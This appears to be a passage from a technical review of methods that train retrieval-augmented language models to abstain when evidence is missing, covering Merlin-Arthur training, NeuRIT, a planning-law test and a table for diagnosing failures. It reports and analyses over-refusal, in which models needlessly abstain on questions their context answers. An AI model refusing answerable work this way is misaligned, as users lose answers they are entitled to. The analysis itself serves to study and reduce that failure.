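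On SQuAD 2.0, soundness was 12 to 19 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was smaller than on HotpotQA, probably because SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning already trains the model to abstain in some cases.

Merlin-Arthur training had weak results on TriviaQA. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it left soundness unchanged for Llama-3.2-1B, lowered it by two points for Llama-3.2-3B, and lowered it from 92 to 85 percent for Qwen3-4B. The researchers' version of TriviaQA includes unanswerable questions, and ordinary fine-tuning on them raised Llama-3.2-3B's soundness from 62 to 95 percent. That left little room for Morgana to improve it further, but doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3-4B. One possible cause is that Morgana's loss term accepts remembered answers, which models are most likely to attempt, and sometimes get wrong, on trivia questions.

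The table has no margins of error, so differences of two or three points mean little. The figures for the released models are especially imprecise because they come from the first training batch. If that batch held 128 questions, the 35 percent for Llama-3.2-1B on HotpotQA is based on about 65 of them, and the true rate could be between about 25 and 48 percent, which is still far below 90.

These results are less uniform than the preprint's summary suggests. The summary reports a wrong-answer rate 25 to 60 points lower than that of the released models and 2 to 50 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. In the table above, the difference from ordinary fine-tuning ranges from 68 points lower to 7 points higher. The summary may refer to soundness over all questions, including those the model got wrong from the original context.

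### Five datasets and a larger model

Parcalabescu's later post adds Qwen2.5-32B and two more multi-hop datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Across the five datasets, Merlin-Arthur training reduced wrong answers on insufficient contexts by up to 35 percentage points compared with the prompted models, and by 18 to 20 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Both kinds of training produced about the same accuracy on questions that called for an answer. Models also learned to abstain on 2WikiMultihopQA, which, like HotpotQA, has no questions marked as unanswerable.

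The score derived from completeness and soundness was between 0.55 and 0.6 in five of the six settings tested, which corresponds to an effective error of 8 to 9 percent on questions the model could already answer. These figures aren't directly comparable with the preprint's, since the post defines soundness strictly and covers more models and datasets, but they suggest the benefit is not limited to very small models.

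### The German planning-law test

The benchmarks resemble the training data, so a task the model has not trained on is a better test of the method. Parcalabescu's test on the approval file for a hydrogen pipeline used such a task. It included two versions of an internal Aleph Alpha model with 30 billion parameters, one trained with the Merlin-Arthur method, using reinforcement learning, and one trained without it. Both versions learned from the same data, which had little to do with planning law.

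For each of the 100 items, the model receives excerpts from applications, environmental reports and compensation plans, usually 20,000 to 30,000 characters in all. It outputs "True", "False" or "Reject".

The Merlin-Arthur model correctly abstained on 20 of the 22 items that the file doesn't answer, while its ordinarily trained twin abstained on 11. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each abstained on 16, and Claude Opus 5 abstained on 6. The company queried these four models on 12 August 2026 with reasoning effort set to high. More reasoning did not reliably help. On the item about an exemption from nature-protection rules, GPT-5.5 used 2,035 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.6 used 166, but both wrongly replied "True".

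#### Chance and over-refusal

The gap between the twins is probably not due to chance. In the least favourable case, the Merlin-Arthur model was right on 11 items where its twin was wrong, and wrong on 2 where its twin was right. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. The lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is much less certain. Even in the most favourable case, a split of 4 to 0, two equally good models would produce a result this uneven one time in eight. Both calculations treat the items as independent, although they all concern one project.

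Over all 100 items, the Merlin-Arthur model gave 5 wrong verdicts and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 15, but Parcalabescu describes Opus 4.8 as the most accurate system overall. Opus 4.8 had at most 85 correct replies, and the Merlin-Arthur model had fewer, so at most 84. Since only 5 of its replies were wrong verdicts, the Merlin-Arthur model must have abstained on at least 11 of the 78 items that the file does answer, an over-refusal rate of at least 14 percent.

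Parcalabescu argues that a wrong verdict is worse than a needless abstention, which is reasonable for legal work. A user who would have to research every abstention by hand might still prefer Opus 4.8.

A correct abstention can also be based on a misreading. On the exemption item, the Merlin-Arthur model output "Reject" with the explanation that the file did not mention anyone applying for an exemption. According to Parcalabescu's analysis, the file shows that one was sought for a landscape-protection area but lacks the legal ground for granting it.

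#### Who ran the test

The method's developer ran the test on one project's files, once per item. Parcalabescu herself calls it a small, early evaluation. The company published every input and output, so outsiders can check the scoring, but repeating the main comparison would require access to its internal model. No one seems to have replicated the test independently.

The two versions may also differ in training method as well as in their contexts. If the ordinarily trained version had supervised training, part of the gap could come from the switch to reinforcement learning. A third version, trained with the same reinforcement learning but without Morgana, would separate the effect of Morgana from that of reinforcement learning.

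Regime Boundary Alignment and GRACE, both from other groups, show that training on supportive and misleading contexts reduces unsupported answers. Their results support the general approach but not the specific contribution of Merlin and Morgana.

### Robustness-tuned models under a different retriever

Many models are trained to be robust, which means answering correctly even when the search results are poor. Two comparisons from 2026 tested such models under conditions that differed from those in training.

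Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, introduced NeuRIT, which first looks for neurons (single units in a model's feed-forward layers) that respond to relevant and irrelevant documents. They showed Llama-3-8B about 400 HotpotQA questions, each with a relevant and an irrelevant document. For each neuron, they estimated how much a document affected the answer by changing that neuron's activity. Most of the neurons that mattered for one kind of document also mattered for the other. They kept 100 neurons linked to relevant documents, 100 linked to irrelevant ones, and 30 linked to both.

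Training then has two stages. The first updates only the neurons linked to irrelevant documents and trains the model to end its reply immediately when the context is useless. The second updates all three groups of neurons, along with the three layers where the "irrelevant" and "both" groups are densest. The target is a GPT-4.1 mini summary of whatever in the retrieved documents bears on the question.

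Lee and colleagues replaced SPLADE-v3, the retriever in their main experiments, with Contriever, without retraining. The table shows average accuracy on five datasets that they tested with both retrievers. PA-RAG is a rival method that trains on preferences for informative, robust and well-cited replies.

| Model | SPLADE-v3 | Contriever | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no robustness training | 63.5% | 60.3% | −3.2 |
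| RetRobust | 60.8% | 61.1% | +0.3 |
| PA-RAG | 67.6% | 63.5% | −4.1 |
| NeuRIT | 70.1% | 67.3% | −2.8 |

NeuRIT kept its lead of about 7 points over the untuned model, and PA-RAG kept most of its smaller lead. Although NeuRIT was trained only on HotpotQA, it also raised the average score of four other base models above that of their untuned versions. The largest of these had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to much bigger models.

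RetRobust did not transfer well. It starts from Llama-2-13B, so the fair comparison is with the untuned chat version of that model. Over seven datasets with SPLADE-v3, the untuned version averaged 59.9 percent and RetRobust averaged 56.1 percent. Even on Natural Questions, which supplied its training questions, RetRobust scored 53.2 percent and the untuned version 60.8 percent. Possible reasons are that RetRobust was trained with a single passage per question, whereas these contexts contained several, and that the prompt differed from the one used in its training.

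#### Accuracy without evidence

In Lee and colleagues' tests, NeuRIT raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 79.2 to 86.7 percent when the context contained the reference answer, and from 20.4 to 25.8 percent when it did not. They take the second gain as a sign that the model filters out noise and hallucinates less.

The second increase is a concern for a model that should abstain. Correct answers from such contexts are normally unsupported, so a model that always abstained there would score 0. NeuRIT gave correct answers there at least a quarter of the time. The score also doesn't separate abstentions from wrong answers among the other replies. Some contexts may still have supported the answer in different words, but that would affect the untuned model too.

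The first of the two training stages, which teaches the model to decline to answer, lowered average accuracy on five datasets from the untuned model's 62.1 percent to 61.2 percent. After both stages, accuracy was 68.5 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the first stage alone can suppress useful evidence. This is a mild case of the over-refusal that results from training only on misleading contexts.

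### Other subjects and kinds of noise

Won and colleagues tested several systems on medicine, biology, astronomy and general knowledge. Their own system passes each context through the small classifier described earlier, which blocks contexts that seem to contain misleading text. An 8-billion-parameter model then answers from the remaining contexts or abstains. They compared this system with two versions of Divide-then-Align, including DTA-RAAT, which puts more emphasis on answering despite noise.

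DTA-RAAT answered all 289 astronomy questions, and 262 of its answers counted as wrong. This count somewhat overstates its failures. In 104 of the contexts, a passage with the real evidence appeared beside a false or misleading one. The scoring required the model to abstain there, so even a correct answer, which robustness training aims for, would have counted as an error. Another 86 contexts had no evidence. Even if every answer on those 190 contexts counted as wrong, 72 errors remain among the 99 contexts that supported an answer.

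The medical results let us separate abstention errors from reading errors. The counts below are calculated from the published totals for 116 contexts that supported an answer and 375 that called for abstention.

| Reply | DTA-chatQA | Won and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, context supports one | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong answer, context supports one | 52 | 54 |
| Abstention, context supports an answer | 10 | 16 |
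| Correct abstention | 108 | 289 |
| Answer where abstention was required | 267 | 86 |

Together, the classifier and the fine-tuned model prevented 181 answers where the system should have abstained, but lost 8 correct answers. They did not reduce reading errors. When the context supported an answer and the system gave one, it was wrong about half the time with or without them. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Won and colleagues' system used a model specialised in medicine and had some additional training on medical examples.

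Most of the noise is artificial, made by replacing the answer, negating the statement or moving it to another subject. The results therefore show how the systems handle those alterations, and errors in a real archive may look different.

### Telling the failures apart

A wrong answer or a needless abstention can have several causes, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, giving abstention less weight reduces over-refusal, but it makes a model that already answers from memory more likely to keep doing so. The table lists five failures with a first test for each.

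| Failure | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | The model abstains although the context settles the question | Remove the distractors and ask again | Add cluttered supportive contexts, correct wrong "abstain" labels, or give abstention less weight |
| Fallback to memory | The answer stays the same when the evidence disappears or changes | Ask without context, then change the deciding fact | Accept only abstention on misleading contexts, including for questions the model can answer from memory |
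| Reliance on a giveaway cue | Scores are high on pairs built like the training pairs and low on real search failures | Put the suspected cue into supportive contexts | Balance the cue across both contexts and train again |
| Evidence found but misread | The model cites the right passage and gives a wrong answer | Show only the deciding evidence | Train on harder supportive contexts, or use a stronger model |
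| Repetition of a false document | The answer agrees with the context but not with a reliable source | Compare the document with an independent copy | Remove outdated or corrupted files, and search for a second source |

Several of these tests can use the same question. In the supplier case, a tester could ask whether a notice sent after 15 working days was in time, showing the model in turn the whole contract, the deadline clause alone, the contract without that clause, and the contract with "ten" changed to "twenty".

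| What the model does | Whole contract | Deadline clause alone | Clause removed | "Ten" changed to "twenty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence | No | No | Abstains | Yes |
| Refuses when there is clutter | Abstains | No | Abstains | Abstains |
| Repeats a remembered or habitual answer | No | No | No | No |
| Treats any deadline as met | Yes | Yes | Abstains | Yes |

A model that reads the clause and one that always replies "no" give the same answer on the whole contract, but a tester can tell them apart by using the two altered contracts. One question isn't enough, because a guess has an even chance of being right, so a tester would repeat this with many contracts and count the patterns of answers.

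#### Over-refusal in ordinary use

Test sets often contain as many misleading contexts as supportive ones, which makes over-refusal look less important than it is for most users. The model from the earlier example abstained on 6 percent of supportive contexts and 78 percent of misleading ones. If the retriever misses the evidence for only 50 of 1,000 questions, the model abstains needlessly on 57 questions and correctly on 39, so about 59 percent of its abstentions are mistakes. It also gives 11 unsupported answers.

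Users may start to ignore abstentions if they learn that most are mistaken. Developers should therefore measure abstention on a test set where searches fail as often as they expect in use, as well as on one with equal numbers of supportive and misleading contexts.

When the model answers from the deciding evidence alone but not from the whole context, it needs more training on contexts that include distracting passages. When it abstains on both, the developer should check which questions it refuses. If they all involve deadlines in annexes, for example, the likely cause is a group of wrong labels, which changing the weight of abstention would not fix.

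#### Memory or a remaining clue

A model that answers correctly when given a misleading context may have remembered the answer or found evidence left in the context. Running the model closed-book, with no context, helps to tell which. If it answers correctly only with the misleading context, someone should reread that context for a second copy of the evidence.

Changing the deciding fact in a document tests whether the model follows the evidence when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. A model may abstain correctly when the evidence is removed but still repeat an old answer when the document changes. This failure matters when a contract amendment or a new law has replaced what the model learned.

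#### A cue or an unfamiliar gap

A model may do much worse on new misleading contexts because its training never included that kind of gap in the evidence, so a sharp fall in performance doesn't prove that it relied on a cue. The model trained with Regime Boundary Alignment, for example, probably hadn't seen such gaps in training when it answered from half of the evidence.

Adding the suspected cue to supportive contexts separates the two explanations. Suppose the misleading training contexts had "..." in place of the evidence. The tester can replace some filler in a supportive context with "..." and leave the deadline clause intact. If the model now abstains, it is responding to the placeholder. If it still answers correctly, the placeholder is probably not the cause, and the training set may need more varied gaps.

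#### Misreading

Won and colleagues' medical results show why misreading evidence needs a separate remedy from missing evidence. Training a model to abstain when evidence is missing doesn't teach it to interpret the evidence it has. If a developer rewards abstention in response to every wrong answer, the model may only learn to refuse where it used to misread, even when a model that interpreted the evidence better could have answered.

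Showing the model only the deciding evidence helps locate the fault. If the model then answers correctly, the surrounding text had distracted it. If it still treats 15 days as less than 10, the fault lies in the comparison, and the developer could train on similar comparisons or let ordinary software do the arithmetic.

#### False documents

When "ten" becomes "twenty" in a contract, answering "yes" is correct in a reading test but a harmful error if the altered contract is a corrupted copy in the archive. A model with high completeness and soundness can still make this error.

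A system can sometimes detect the problem when the search also returns a true copy. In Won and colleagues' experiments, the classifier flagged suspicious contexts, and the system then removed each of the five passages in turn and rechecked the other four. When it found a set that seemed clean, the larger model tried to answer from it. This step raised accuracy from 24.7 to 86.7 percent on 113 flagged general-knowledge questions, and from 38.0 to 94.3 percent on 71 questions about recent news.

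These gains may be hard to reproduce with ordinary errors. If one passage gives ten days and another gives twenty, removing either one ends the contradiction, but the remaining text doesn't show whether the correct one is left. If several passages agree and one differs, removing the odd one out works only if the majority is right. The classifier may also have recognised the style of the artificial passages instead of the contradiction.

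If the search returns only the corrupted contract, the system has no contradiction to detect. It can still name the file and version it used, so the user can check the deadline against the signed original.
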